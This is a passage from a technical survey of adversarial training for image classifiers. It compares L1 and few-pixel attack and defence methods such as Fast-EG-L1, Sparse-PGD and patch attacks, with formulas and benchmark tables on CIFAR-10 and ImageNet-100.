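L1 training also helps against few-pixel attacks. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 models with Sparse-RS, a gradient-free attack that could change 18 pixels and query the network 10,000 times. The L1-trained model kept 40.9% accuracy and E-AT kept 39.5%, against 13.2% for the L2-trained model, 7.3% for the L∞-trained one and 0.1% for an undefended network. This is substantial transfer, because changing 18 pixels completely can produce an L1 distance of 54, which is 4.5 times the budget the L1 model trained on.

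Robustness to other kinds of image change is harder to achieve. The same tests included small patches, coloured frames, artificial fog and snow, and elastic distortion. The L1-trained model classified only 8.6% of the test images correctly under every attack. The E-AT model, the best of those tested, managed 15.9%. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) found similar weaknesses in 16 defended models, using nine types of attack that included spatial and colour changes. Every model did worse than random guessing under the attack that was most effective against it.

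## 2023: single-step L1 training without collapse

Ten-step L1-APGD keeps L1 training stable but needs several times the computation of a single-step attack. In 2023 Jiang, Liu and colleagues proposed a stable single-step method in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*. They found that L1 training collapses more readily than L2 or L∞ training and traced this to the top-k step that earlier L1 attacks share.

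### Overfitting to sparse perturbations

From a clean image, one top-k step always changes exactly k colour values (31 in SLIDE), those with the largest gradients. Ten SLIDE steps can change at most 310 values, and they change fewer when steps pick the same values or the projection removes small changes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that top-k attacks are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations. A network trained on these attacks may learn to resist only sparse perturbations and stay vulnerable to denser ones of the same L1 size.

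This explanation fits Croce and Hein's SLIDE runs better than their own hypothesis of constant sparsity, since only the sparser of the two runs collapsed. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives the same explanation and adds that L1-AutoAttack finds dense perturbations that SLIDE misses.

The L1-only network of Maini and colleagues is harder to explain because the pointwise attack, which changes few pixels, cut its accuracy to 8.4%. Its training attack changed 5 to 20 values per step, so the network should have resisted sparse perturbations and failed against dense ones. But the training attack ran for 50 iterations, so its finished perturbations may have contained hundreds of small changes and been denser than the pointwise ones. If so, the network overfitted to the density its training attack produced, which need not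 be low.

Sparsity alone also cannot leave a network open to dense attacks. Suppose the loss were linear over the whole allowed set, and set the pixel range aside. Spreading the budget evenly over the k values with the largest gradients would then raise the loss by

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} |w_i|$$

where $w$ is the gradient. This is ε times an average that can only fall as k grows. A network that resisted the 31-value perturbation would therefore also resist the 154-value one. A network that resists the first and not the second must have a loss that curves between the clean image and the dense perturbation. The L1 collapse thus involves the same loss of local linearity as the L∞ collapse, and the sparsity of the training perturbations determines where in the allowed set the network goes undefended.

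### Fast-EG-L1

Jiang and colleagues replaced the top-k step with an ordinary gradient step. They called the method Fast-EG-L1, where EG stands for Euclidean geometry. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Start from a perturbation δ inside the L1 ball, either zero or random.
2. Compute the gradient $w$ of the loss and divide it by its Euclidean length $\lVert w \rVert_2$.
3. Move δ a distance of √ε in that direction. At ε = 12 the distance is 3.46.
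4. Project the result onto an L1 ball of radius 2ε, which is 24, and not onto the ball of radius 12 used for testing.
5. Update the network's weights on the altered image.

As a formula, the attack is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{2\varepsilon}\left(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\Pi_{2\varepsilon}$ is the projection.

The starting point makes little difference here because an L1 ball has so many dimensions. Even at the edge of the ball of radius 24, a random point changes each of the 3,072 values by less than 0.008 on average, so the gradient step mostly determines the result. But under L∞, a random start changes values by a large fraction of the allowed amount.

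The step length √ε has a geometric meaning. If every change has size at most 1, then each squared change is no larger than the change itself, so

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = \sum_i \delta_i^2 \le \sum_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A perturbation that respects both the L1 budget and the pixel range therefore has a Euclidean length of at most √ε. The longest such perturbations change twelve values by 1 each and leave the rest unchanged. Fast-EG-L1 takes a step of the same length but distributes it among the values according to the gradient.

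### Sparsity from the shape of the gradient

From a clean image, the projected perturbation has the form

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\cdot\max\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{|w_i|}{\lVert w \rVert_2} - \lambda,\ 0\right)$$

where λ is the common amount that the L1 projection subtracts from every change. A value stays in the perturbation if its share of the gradient is large enough to survive the subtraction. The number of survivors depends on the whole gradient, so it differs from image to image and shifts during training.

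The concentration measure of Mehouachi and Jabari, $R = (\lVert w \rVert_1 / \lVert w \rVert_2)^2$, makes this precise. Before projection, the L1 size of the step is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{\lVert w \rVert_2} = \sqrt{\varepsilon R}$$

The perturbation exceeds the training budget of 2ε only if R is above 4ε, which is 48 at the usual ε of 12, and the projection then removes the smallest changes. More concentrated gradients have a lower R, so their perturbations already fit inside the ball and the projection leaves them unchanged.

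The table gives the results of these formulas at ε = 12 for four idealised gradients. In the exponential gradient, many entries are small and a few are several times the average. The entries of the bell-curve gradient are more similar in size.

| Gradient over 3,072 values | R | L1 size of the step | Values changed, radius 12 | Values changed, radius 24 | Average change, radius 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
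| 20 equal entries, the rest zero | 20 | 15.5 | 20 | 20 | 0.775 |
| Exponential | 1,536 | 136 | about 270 | about 540 | 0.044 |
| Bell curve | about 1,960 | 153 | about 430 | about 770 | 0.031 |
| All entries equal | 3,072 | 192 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 0.008 |

A single SLIDE step would change 31 values in the last three cases and 20 in the first, where only 20 entries have a nonzero gradient. With real gradients, a Fast-EG-L1 perturbation is many times denser than a SLIDE one unless the gradient is very concentrated. The higher density removes the bias that Jiang and colleagues blame for the collapse.

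Fast-EG-L1 may spread its perturbations over too many values. If gradient magnitudes are exponentially distributed, its perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.5. This is less than half the length at the corners of the allowed set, where a dozen values change completely. Training therefore rarely includes perturbations near those corners unless the gradients become concentrated, whereas ten steps of L1-APGD can move towards them. This could explain some of the accuracy gap between Fast-EG-L1 and multi-step training, which is more accurate.

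### The pixel range

Jiang and colleagues limit the perturbation only by its L1 norm, so their update projects it onto the L1 ball without accounting for the valid pixel range. Clipping the altered image to that range afterwards shrinks the perturbation, leaving some of the budget unused.

Clipping removes little of a dense perturbation, because small changes seldom push a value past the limit. If the image's colour values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, clipping removes only about 4% of the perturbation for the exponential gradient. For the gradient with 20 equal entries it removes about 39%, because each of those values would change by 0.775 and often has less room than that. The doubled training budget makes up for this only in the first case, where the clipped perturbation still has an L1 size of about 23, well above the test budget of 12. In the second case the size is only about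 9.5. Photographs contain more pure black and white than an even spread, so clipping probably removes somewhat more in practice.

Fast-EG-L1 therefore depends much less on the exact projection than L1-APGD, which takes long and increasingly sparse steps. It would be easy to test whether the box-aware projection improves Fast-EG-L1, and the projection might matter for images with concentrated gradients.

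### Accuracy and training time

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with multi-step training and with single-step methods, most of which were originally L∞ defences. One, ATTA, needs fewer attack steps because it reuses perturbations from the previous epoch. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and training time in hours. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 | Hours, CIFAR-10 | Hours, CIFAR-100 | Hours, ImageNet-100 |
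|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (multi-step) | 55.77% | 42.18% | – | 2.58 | 2.58 | – |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.27% | 38.03% | 46.74% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 22.11 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 36.46% | 45.82% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 29.18 |
| ATTA | 46.57% | 33.74% | – | 0.67 | 0.68 | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 35.79% | 30.28% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 23.53 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 33.19% | – | 1.52 | 1.52 | – |
| FGSM with random start | 36.29% | 33.23% | 36.64% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 22.12 |

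Fast-EG-L1 reaches the highest single-step accuracy on all three datasets. AdaAT, another fast method, has the lowest, at 31.84%, 28.64% and 28.62%. Fast-EG-L1 takes about a quarter as long as multi-step training on both CIFAR datasets, and its robust accuracy is 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points lower on CIFAR-100. At the CIFAR-10 ratio, a multi-step run on ImageNet-100 would take about 85 hours, compared with 22 for Fast-EG-L1.

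The lead over NuAT, the runner-up, is 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on ImageNet-100. Croce and Hein measured a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs of their own L1 training, so the accuracy advantage is modest. The saving of a quarter to a third in training time is better established. NuAT did surprisingly well, given that it is erratic under L∞. Pan and Yao measured 10.20% for it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 19.77% for multi-step training.

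Not all of the L∞ remedies carry over to L1. GradAlign takes twice as long as FGSM with a random start and scores within a tenth of a point of it on both CIFAR datasets. This is some evidence against the argument that the L1 collapse needs a curved loss, since GradAlign penalises curvature. However, the original penalty compares gradients at points drawn from an L∞ ball, and an L1 attacker can change a few values much more than those points do. The loss may still curve in those directions even if it is flat nearby. N-FGSM scores higher than FGSM with a random start on both CIFAR datasets but six points lower on ImageNet-100.

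These numbers aren't comparable with the 60.3% that Croce and Hein's network reached in 2021, because the training set-ups differ. Ten-step L1-APGD training alone has produced results from 53.1% to 60.3% in different groups' experiments, a wider range than the gap between single-step and multi-step training in the table. The fair comparison for 50.27% is the 55.77% from Jiang and colleagues' own multi-step run. Using the 2021 figure would make the accuracy lost by training with a single step look nearly twice as large. The hours depend on the hardware, so they are also comparable only within the table.

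### The contribution of the larger training budget

Fast-EG-L1 differs from a top-k method in both the direction of its step and the radius of its training ball. Jiang and colleagues varied the radius on CIFAR-10 but always tested at ε = 12. The last row below is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack.

| Training radius | 12 (ε) | 18 (1.5ε) | 24 (2ε) | 30 (2.5ε) | 36 (3ε) |
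|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.70% | 78.35% | 76.14% | 72.77% | 70.05% |
| Robust accuracy | 38.15% | 48.85% | 50.27% | 49.63% | 48.10% |
| Share that withstands the attack | 55% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 69% |

Most of the improvement comes from doubling the radius to 24, which accounts for 12.1 points of the 14.0-point lead over FGSM with a random start. At the ordinary radius, the Euclidean step scores 38.15%, only two points above FGSM and well below N-FGSM, ATTA and NuAT. The comparison does not isolate the step's own contribution, because it lacks a top-k method trained at radius 24. Such a method would show whether the larger radius helps only with a dense step.

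Training against a larger budget normally lowers clean accuracy, as it does from radius 18 upward. But moving from radius 12, in the first column, to 18 raises clean accuracy by almost nine points and robust accuracy by almost eleven. A weak attack at radius 12 doesn't explain this, because it should have produced high clean accuracy and low robustness, and the network has neither. The result would fit a run that collapsed and fell back on an early checkpoint. It is close to that of Wong and colleagues' early-stopped L∞ run, which ended at 71.14% clean and 38.86% robust accuracy. The resemblance is only suggestive, but it's possible that the larger radius prevents the collapse and that the Euclidean step alone does not.

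One reason it might is that projecting onto the larger ball makes the training perturbations denser as well as longer. For a gradient with exponentially distributed entries, doubling the radius doubles the number of changed values, from about 270 to 540, and leaves the average size of each change at 0.044. Density should help if the account of Jiang and colleagues is right. Length may help too, since N-FGSM avoids the L∞ collapse with perturbations longer than the test budget allows.

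Beyond a radius of 24, the network gives up more clean accuracy for each gain in robustness. Going from 24 to 36 lowers clean accuracy by six points and raises the share of images that withstand the attack by only three. Robust accuracy itself stays within about two points of its peak from 18 to 36, so the method is not sensitive to the exact choice. The paper's claim that the method adds no hyper-parameters to tune rests on this and on using the same two settings, √ε and 2ε, on every dataset. However, the lead over NuAT on CIFAR-10 disappears at 36.

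### Other single-step results under L1

A year before Fast-EG-L1, *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, by Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, presented NCAT, which trains against several norms with one attack step and also has a version for L1 alone. The paper's supplement reports tests of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack and with elastic distortion, which warps the image.

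| Training | Attack steps | Unaltered images | Square Attack, L1 (ε = 12) | Square Attack, L∞ (8/255) | Elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 10 | 87.1% | 71.8% | 40.8% | 48.7% |
| NCAT, L1 only | 1 | 81.7% | 65.2% | 48.5% | 54.1% |
| NCAT, several norms | 1 | 80.3% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 71.4% |

Under the L1 Square Attack, the one-step L1 network is 6.6 points behind the ten-step one. Most of this gap is also present on unaltered images, where the one-step network is 5.4 points behind. However, the one-step network does better than the ten-step one under L∞ attacks and elastic distortion, which L1-APGD training does not target.

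These L1 scores come from Square Attack alone, a weak test of L1 robustness, so they are much too high to compare with Fast-EG-L1's 50.27%. The ten-step network is probably Croce and Hein's 2021 model, since the two have the same clean accuracy. If so, its robust accuracy falls from 71.8% to 60.3% under the full L1-AutoAttack. A similar drop would put the one-step NCAT network in the low fifties, near Fast-EG-L1, but the size of the drop varies between networks.

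There is little evidence on Fast-EG-L1 from outside the original group. Zhong and colleagues trained a Fast-EG-L1 network at a radius of 24 as their L1 reference, and it did not collapse, but Chen Liu is an author of both their paper and the original. Pan and Yao reimplemented twenty-odd methods in 2026, but not Fast-EG-L1, and their benchmark has no L1 results.

Single-step L∞ training has caught up with multi-step training in that benchmark's controlled comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single-step method LIET reached 19.88% accuracy under L∞ AutoAttack in 11,463 seconds, while multi-step training reached 19.77% in 28,573 seconds. Single-step L1 training still lags behind, and its best result still appears to be the one from 2023, which is 5.5 points below multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points below on CIFAR-100.

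## 2024: training against few-pixel attacks with Sparse-PGD

In 2024, PGD0, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2019, was still the standard gradient attack for training against few-pixel perturbations. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, found that networks trained with it have almost no robustness to stronger attacks, and replaced it with Sparse-PGD. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 89.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 61.7% when an attacker could change 20 pixels. In *Sparse-PGD*, an extended version that a journal accepted in November 2025, Zhong and Liu added attacks confined to patches, rows and other shapes. Some of these attacks change at most 20 pixels and reduce accuracy below 61.7%, so that figure probably overstates the network's robustness.

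### Storing colours and positions separately

PGD0 resets every pixel outside the top 20 at each step, so a pixel that narrowly misses the cut loses its progress. Sparse-PGD avoids this by writing the perturbation as a product:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here $p$ lists a colour change for each of the 3,072 values, and $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in use and a 0 for the rest. The only limits are that $p$ must keep the image's values between 0 and 1 and $m$ can contain at most $k$ ones. Imtiaz and colleagues used the same split in their 2022 attack, SAIF, but its update rule, based on the Frank–Wolfe method, tends to get stuck on adversarially trained networks.

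A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so Sparse-PGD gives each pixel $i$ a continuous score $s_i$ and switches on the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw the colour changes $p$ and the scores $s$ at random, and switch on the top $k$ pixels.
2. Compute the gradient $w$ of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move the colour changes by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the pixel range.
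4. Move the scores along their own gradient, and switch on the new top $k$.
5. Stop if the network misclassifies the image. If the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, draw new random scores. Then return to the second step.

The gradient for the score of pixel $i$ is

$$g_i = \sigma'(s_i) \sum_{c=1}^{3} w_{ic}\, p_{ic}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\sigma'$ is its slope. The sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched on pixel $i$ with its stored colour. Every pixel has such an estimate at every step, including the pixels that are off. Strictly, the top-$k$ selection blocks this gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection as it is. Zhong and colleagues simply leave the selection out when they compute the gradient.

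Sparse-PGD can switch from A to B in the earlier example of two greyscale pixels, where PGD0 stayed stuck on A. Suppose A is on with a stored change of 1 and a score of 1.2, while B is off with a stored change of 0.6 and a score of 0.8. The gradient is 0.5 at A and 2 at B, so A contributes about 0.5 to the loss and B would contribute about 1.2. With score steps of length 0.5 and everything else fixed, the scores become 1.36 for A and 1.27 for B after one step, then 1.55 and 1.74 after two. B replaces A at the second step because its score still includes the gain from the first. On CIFAR-10, the step has length 8 across 1,024 scores, or about 0.25 per pixel.

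### Two gradients for the colours

Zhong and colleagues compute the gradient for $p$ in two ways:

$$g_{\text{projected}} = w \odot m, \qquad g_{\text{unprojected}} = w \odot \sigma(s)$$

The projected gradient is zero wherever a pixel is off, so only the $k$ pixels in use change colour and the rest keep their random initial colours. If the mask later selects one of those pixels, the attack has to correct its random colour.

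In the unprojected gradient, the sigmoid of the score replaces the mask. The sigmoid is always positive and the colour step uses only the gradient's sign, so this weighting doesn't affect the step. All 3,072 stored values move by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss, as in an L∞ attack limited only by the pixel range. A pixel that is off therefore already has a damaging colour stored, and its score reflects the effect that colour would have. Zhong and colleagues describe the projected gradient as better at refining the current choice of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring others.

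They measured what each part of the attack adds by running versions of it, with the projected gradient, on a Fast-EG-L1 network with a budget of 20 pixels:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Colours and mask split, each updated directly | 58.0% |
| Mask chosen through continuous scores | 33.9% |
| Random redrawing of stuck scores | 18.1% |

The split alone makes the attack weaker than PGD0. The scores cut accuracy by 24 points, and redrawing them cuts it by another 16. Step sizes hardly matter on this network. Accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6% as the colour step varied from 1/16 to 1, and between 18.1% and 21.0% as the score step varied by the same factor.

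### Sparse-AutoAttack

To measure robustness, Zhong and colleagues combined three attacks into Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, and finally Sparse-RS. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations per image, and only on images that the network still classifies correctly. Sparse-RS, the gradient-free attack from Croce and colleagues, randomly swaps some of the altered pixels for others and keeps the swap if it moves the network's output towards a mistake.

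Zhong and colleagues left out several features of the L∞, L2 and L1 versions of AutoAttack. Adaptive step sizes, momentum and a loss based on the margin between classes did not help in the few-pixel setting, and attacks aimed at particular wrong classes did worse than a longer untargeted run. Their full set of attacks took 148 minutes for 1,000 images on one V100 graphics card, compared with 604 minutes for CornerSearch and 750 minutes for PGD0 alone, run to convergence.

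### The training recipe

The training attack is a 20-step version of Sparse-PGD. Zhong and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using either the ordinary loss on altered images (sAT) or the TRADES loss (sTRADES). TRADES trains the network to classify the unaltered image correctly and adds a penalty when the attack changes its predictions. Because sAT training was rather unstable, they ran their ablations on sTRADES, and three of the settings they tested mattered a great deal.

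One is the training budget. All the networks below faced the same 20-pixel test under Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Pixels the training attack may change | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

The best training attack alters up to 120 pixels, or 360 colour values, nearly an eighth of the image. Fast-EG-L1 worked best with twice its test budget, whereas L0 training works best with a much larger margin. This is likely because a short attack has little time to find the vulnerable pixels. If an image has 20 vulnerable pixels, a random choice of 20 pixels includes 0.4 of them on average, while a random choice of 120 includes 2.3.

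The choice of gradient matters almost as much. Training with only the projected gradient gave 41.5% robust accuracy, and training with only the unprojected one gave 39.4%. Switching between them every five epochs gave 51.5%, and picking one at random for each batch gave 61.7% and required no extra computation. Zhong and colleagues justify the random choice as a balance between refining and exploring, but the pattern also fits a network that adapts to whichever version of the attack it trains against for long. Sparse L1 attacks had caused a similar problem.

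The third setting is how long the mask may stay unchanged before the attack redraws the scores. The usual three steps gave 51.7%, ten gave 61.7% and twenty gave 60.0%. With a limit of twenty, a 20-step attack never uses new scores, so redrawing them adds at most a point or two in training, although it nearly halved accuracy in the long test attack.

### Stopping at the first mistake

Sparse-PGD stops as soon as the network misclassifies the altered image. In a test, stopping early only saves time, because one success is enough. In training, it means the network learns from the first perturbation that fools it rather than the one with the highest loss.

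In a 2025 follow-up, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu found that 20-step sAT needs this early stop to avoid catastrophic overfitting. If an attack allowed to change 120 pixels completely runs to the end, it can drive the loss very high and make the weight updates too large. Stopping early limits the updates while keeping the perturbations effective. Kim and colleagues' remedy for single-step L∞ training similarly picks the mildest perturbation that fools the model.

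Ten attack steps are enough under L∞, but twenty are not enough on their own under L0. Even with the stop, Zhong and colleagues report that the robustness of sAT fluctuates considerably during training. The final results look unstable too. Separate sAT networks trained for tests at 10, 15 and 20 pixels reached robust accuracies of 57.4%, 37.6% and 36.2%, a drop of about 20 points followed by a drop of about one. The 15-pixel network also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 80.9%, compared with 86.4% for the 10-pixel network and 84.5% for the 20-pixel network.

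On one RTX 6000 Ada card, 20-step sAT took 5.3 hours on CIFAR-10 and 325 hours, nearly two weeks, on ImageNet-100. Zhong and colleagues named this training time as the main obstacle to using the method on very large datasets.

### Robustness to 20 pixels across training norms

The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 test set. The L∞ and L2 rows each show the best of four published networks. The few-pixel rows use a separate network for each test budget, and their clean accuracy is that of the 20-pixel network.

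| Training attacks | Unaltered images | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 84.6% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| L2 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| L1 (L1-APGD) | 80.7% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| L1 (Fast-EG-L1) | 76.2% | 43.2% | 28.0% | 16.8% |
| PGD0, ordinary loss | 77.5% | 15.1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD0, TRADES loss | 90.0% | 13.9% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
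| sAT | 84.5% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

The PGD0-trained networks did worse than networks that never saw a few-pixel attack. The one trained with the ordinary loss kept 56.0% accuracy against PGD0, the attack it trained on, but only 2.4% against the full set of attacks. This is catastrophic overfitting with a multi-step attack. In 2019 Croce and Hein measured 46.0% for their PGD0-trained network at 10 pixels, using CornerSearch. The retrained version, on a different architecture, kept only 20.7% under the same attack. The PGD0 runs used Croce and Hein's settings, so they probably lacked the sixfold training budget. That explains only part of the gap, because sTRADES trained at 20 pixels reached 34.0%.

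L1 robustness carries over to few-pixel attacks, but it drops quickly as more pixels are changed. Both L1-trained networks keep over 40% accuracy at 10 pixels and about 17% at 20. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the robustness transfers because the L1 ball is the tightest convex approximation to the set of few-pixel perturbations, and because L1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse.

The L2 network in the table comes within three points of the L1 networks at 20 pixels, but it is a larger model, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with strong data augmentation. An L2 network with the same PreAct ResNet-18 architecture as the L1 networks reached only 7.2%, so L1 training adds roughly ten points when the architecture is equal. L1 training is still much less effective than training on few-pixel attacks directly.

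These figures are also lower than the 40.9% that Croce and Hein measured in 2021 for a larger L1-trained network with Sparse-RS at 18 pixels. The networks differ, but the attack accounts for some of the gap. On the L1-APGD network at 20 pixels, a tuned Sparse-RS leaves 25.0% accuracy and Sparse-PGD leaves 17.9%.

The ranking is similar on other data. On CIFAR-100 at 10 pixels, sTRADES reached 50.2% robust accuracy and sAT 41.6%, compared with 18.5% for L1-APGD training and 10.2% for the better PGD0 network. On ImageNet-100, the attacker could change 200 of 50,176 pixels, while the attack used in training could change 1,200. sAT kept 61.2% accuracy, Fast-EG-L1 16.6% and PGD0 training 1.8%. Zhong and colleagues later measured 75.8% for sTRADES on the same task. On a set of German traffic signs, with up to 600 pixels changed, sAT kept 85.4% and the PGD0 network 0.0%.

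On CIFAR-10, sTRADES beats sAT by 25 points in robust accuracy at 20 pixels and by five points in accuracy on unaltered images. The ordinary loss trains only on images that may have up to an eighth of their pixels replaced, so some loss of clean accuracy is unsurprising. TRADES instead learns the classes from unaltered images.

### Patches, rows and other shapes

A sticker on a road sign changes a block of neighbouring pixels. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu adapt the attack to such shapes by scoring positions for a whole pattern instead of single pixels. A 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image, for example, has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions. The attack selects the few highest-scoring positions, places the pattern at each and caps the mask at 1 where patterns overlap, which gives the pixel mask $m$. The rest of the attack is unchanged. The pattern can also be a row, column, star or letter, and a one-pixel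 pattern gives the original attack.

Patch attacks need a much smaller colour step than attacks on scattered pixels. Against an sTRADES network, an attack with a single 5×5 patch left 58.1% accuracy at the scattered-pixel default of 0.25 and 26.7% at 0.0125. Letting the mask stay unchanged for 50 steps before redrawing the scores also worked better than the usual three.

The table compares networks trained on scattered pixels with networks trained on the pattern itself. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with sTRADES and the ImageNet-100 networks with sAT. All figures come from the version of Sparse-AutoAttack for the relevant pattern.

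| Pattern | Pixels covered, at most | No defence | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0% | 53.9% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
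| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 1.7% | 14.6% | 39.6% |

Training on the pattern is always better, by 11 to 29 points. Adding patches is a better way to raise the budget in patch training than enlarging them. For two 3×3 patches, adding gave 72.3% and enlarging gave 67.9%.

One of the ImageNet-100 networks used an older patch defence, training against LOAP, a gradient attack that optimises the location of a patch. It kept 72.4% accuracy against LOAP with two 10×10 patches but 0.0% against Sparse-PGD. LOAP training did better on CIFAR-10, with 47.1% accuracy against two 3×3 patches.

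Zhong and Liu attribute the weaker results of the networks trained on scattered pixels to limited robustness against perturbations unseen in training. That is reasonable for rows and the 5×5 patch, which cover more pixels than the network's test budget. But two 3×3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, and an attacker who may change any 20 pixels can change those same 18. Accuracy against 20 arbitrary pixels therefore cannot exceed accuracy against the two patches. The sTRADES network in the patch test is probably the one that scored 61.7%, since the clean accuracy is the same. If so, its true accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%.

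On ImageNet-100 the discrepancy is much larger. The sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 scattered pixels but only 10.0% against two patches that cover at most 200. Both tests used 500 images, so the error is a few points, too small to explain the 51-point gap. Sparse-AutoAttack therefore misses successful L0 perturbations for about half of the images. The patch tests didn't include the L1-trained network, so sAT's real lead over it on this dataset is unknown.

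Zhong and Liu also limited how much each colour value could change, which makes the pattern look like a faint watermark. On an undefended ImageNet-100 network, a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0% with changes of at most 8/255. A circle of 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 44.2% at the same limit and to 8.8% at 64/255.

### Random search beats the gradient

Against the few-pixel networks, attackers who can only query the network do better than those who can read its weights and gradients, although the extra access should not make an attack weaker. The table shows the accuracy of the same networks as before on CIFAR-10 under each attack at 20 pixels.

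| Training attacks | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS (no gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 21.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| L2 | 25.5% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| L1 (L1-APGD) | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| PGD0, ordinary loss | 56.0% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% |
| sAT | 78.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% |

Sparse-PGD is a stronger attack than random search on the L1 and L2 networks, but not on sAT, where it leaves 75.3% accuracy and random search leaves 36.2%. Testing sAT with gradient attacks alone would therefore have made it look about twice as robust. Zhong and colleagues also tested σ-zero, another group's gradient attack, which they adapted to count pixels. It was weak too, leaving 79.8% accuracy on sAT and 85.9% on sTRADES.

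Zhong and colleagues call this gradient masking and attribute it to the shape of the L0 set. The set is not convex, so projecting onto it often moves the perturbation in a quite different direction from the gradient. But the set is the same whichever network is attacked, and Sparse-PGD beats random search on the L1 and L2 networks. So something about the networks trained on few-pixel attacks must also make them hard for gradient attacks.

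One possibility is that their gradients have become uninformative. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a colour value, but a few-pixel attacker can change the value to black or full brightness. A network can respond weakly to small changes and strongly to large ones, as the MNIST networks of 2019 did with their threshold filters. Random search tries the large change directly, so it does not need the gradient.

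The patch results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With two 3×3 patches, Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient cut the sTRADES network's accuracy to 46.9%, while Sparse-RS cut it to 65.5%, so the gradient clearly holds usable information about this network. With scattered pixels, on what is probably the same network, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack, leaving 61.8% accuracy compared with 84.6% for Sparse-PGD. The difference may lie in the search for positions, since there are about 400,000 ways to place two 3×3 patches and more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels.

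Step size is another possible explanation. Zhong and Liu tuned the steps for scattered pixels on the Fast-EG-L1 network, where the choice made little difference. On the sTRADES network, the patch attack failed on more than twice as many images with steps of 0.25 as with steps of 0.0125. If the network has learned to withstand the coarse 20-step attack used in its training, a long attack with equally coarse steps may fail for the same reason. Running the scattered-pixel attack with fine steps on sAT and sTRADES would test this and take little compute.

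Random search probably overstates robustness as well. Its success rate was still rising when Zhong and colleagues stopped at 10,000 queries because more would have taken too much computation. Against sTRADES, it needed an average of 1,643 queries per success. This is far too slow for training, and the networks they trained with Sparse-RS limited to 20 queries per image had only trivial robustness.

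## 2025: why single-step L0 training collapses

Twenty-step sAT is slow. Single-step attacks had already shortened L∞ and L1 training, and Zhong and colleagues tried the same for L0 in their 2025 follow-up. They cut the Sparse-PGD training attack to one step, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it using Sparse-AutoAttack with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Training method | 20 attack steps | 1 attack step |
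|---|---|---|
| sAT | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| sTRADES | 61.7% | 31.0% |

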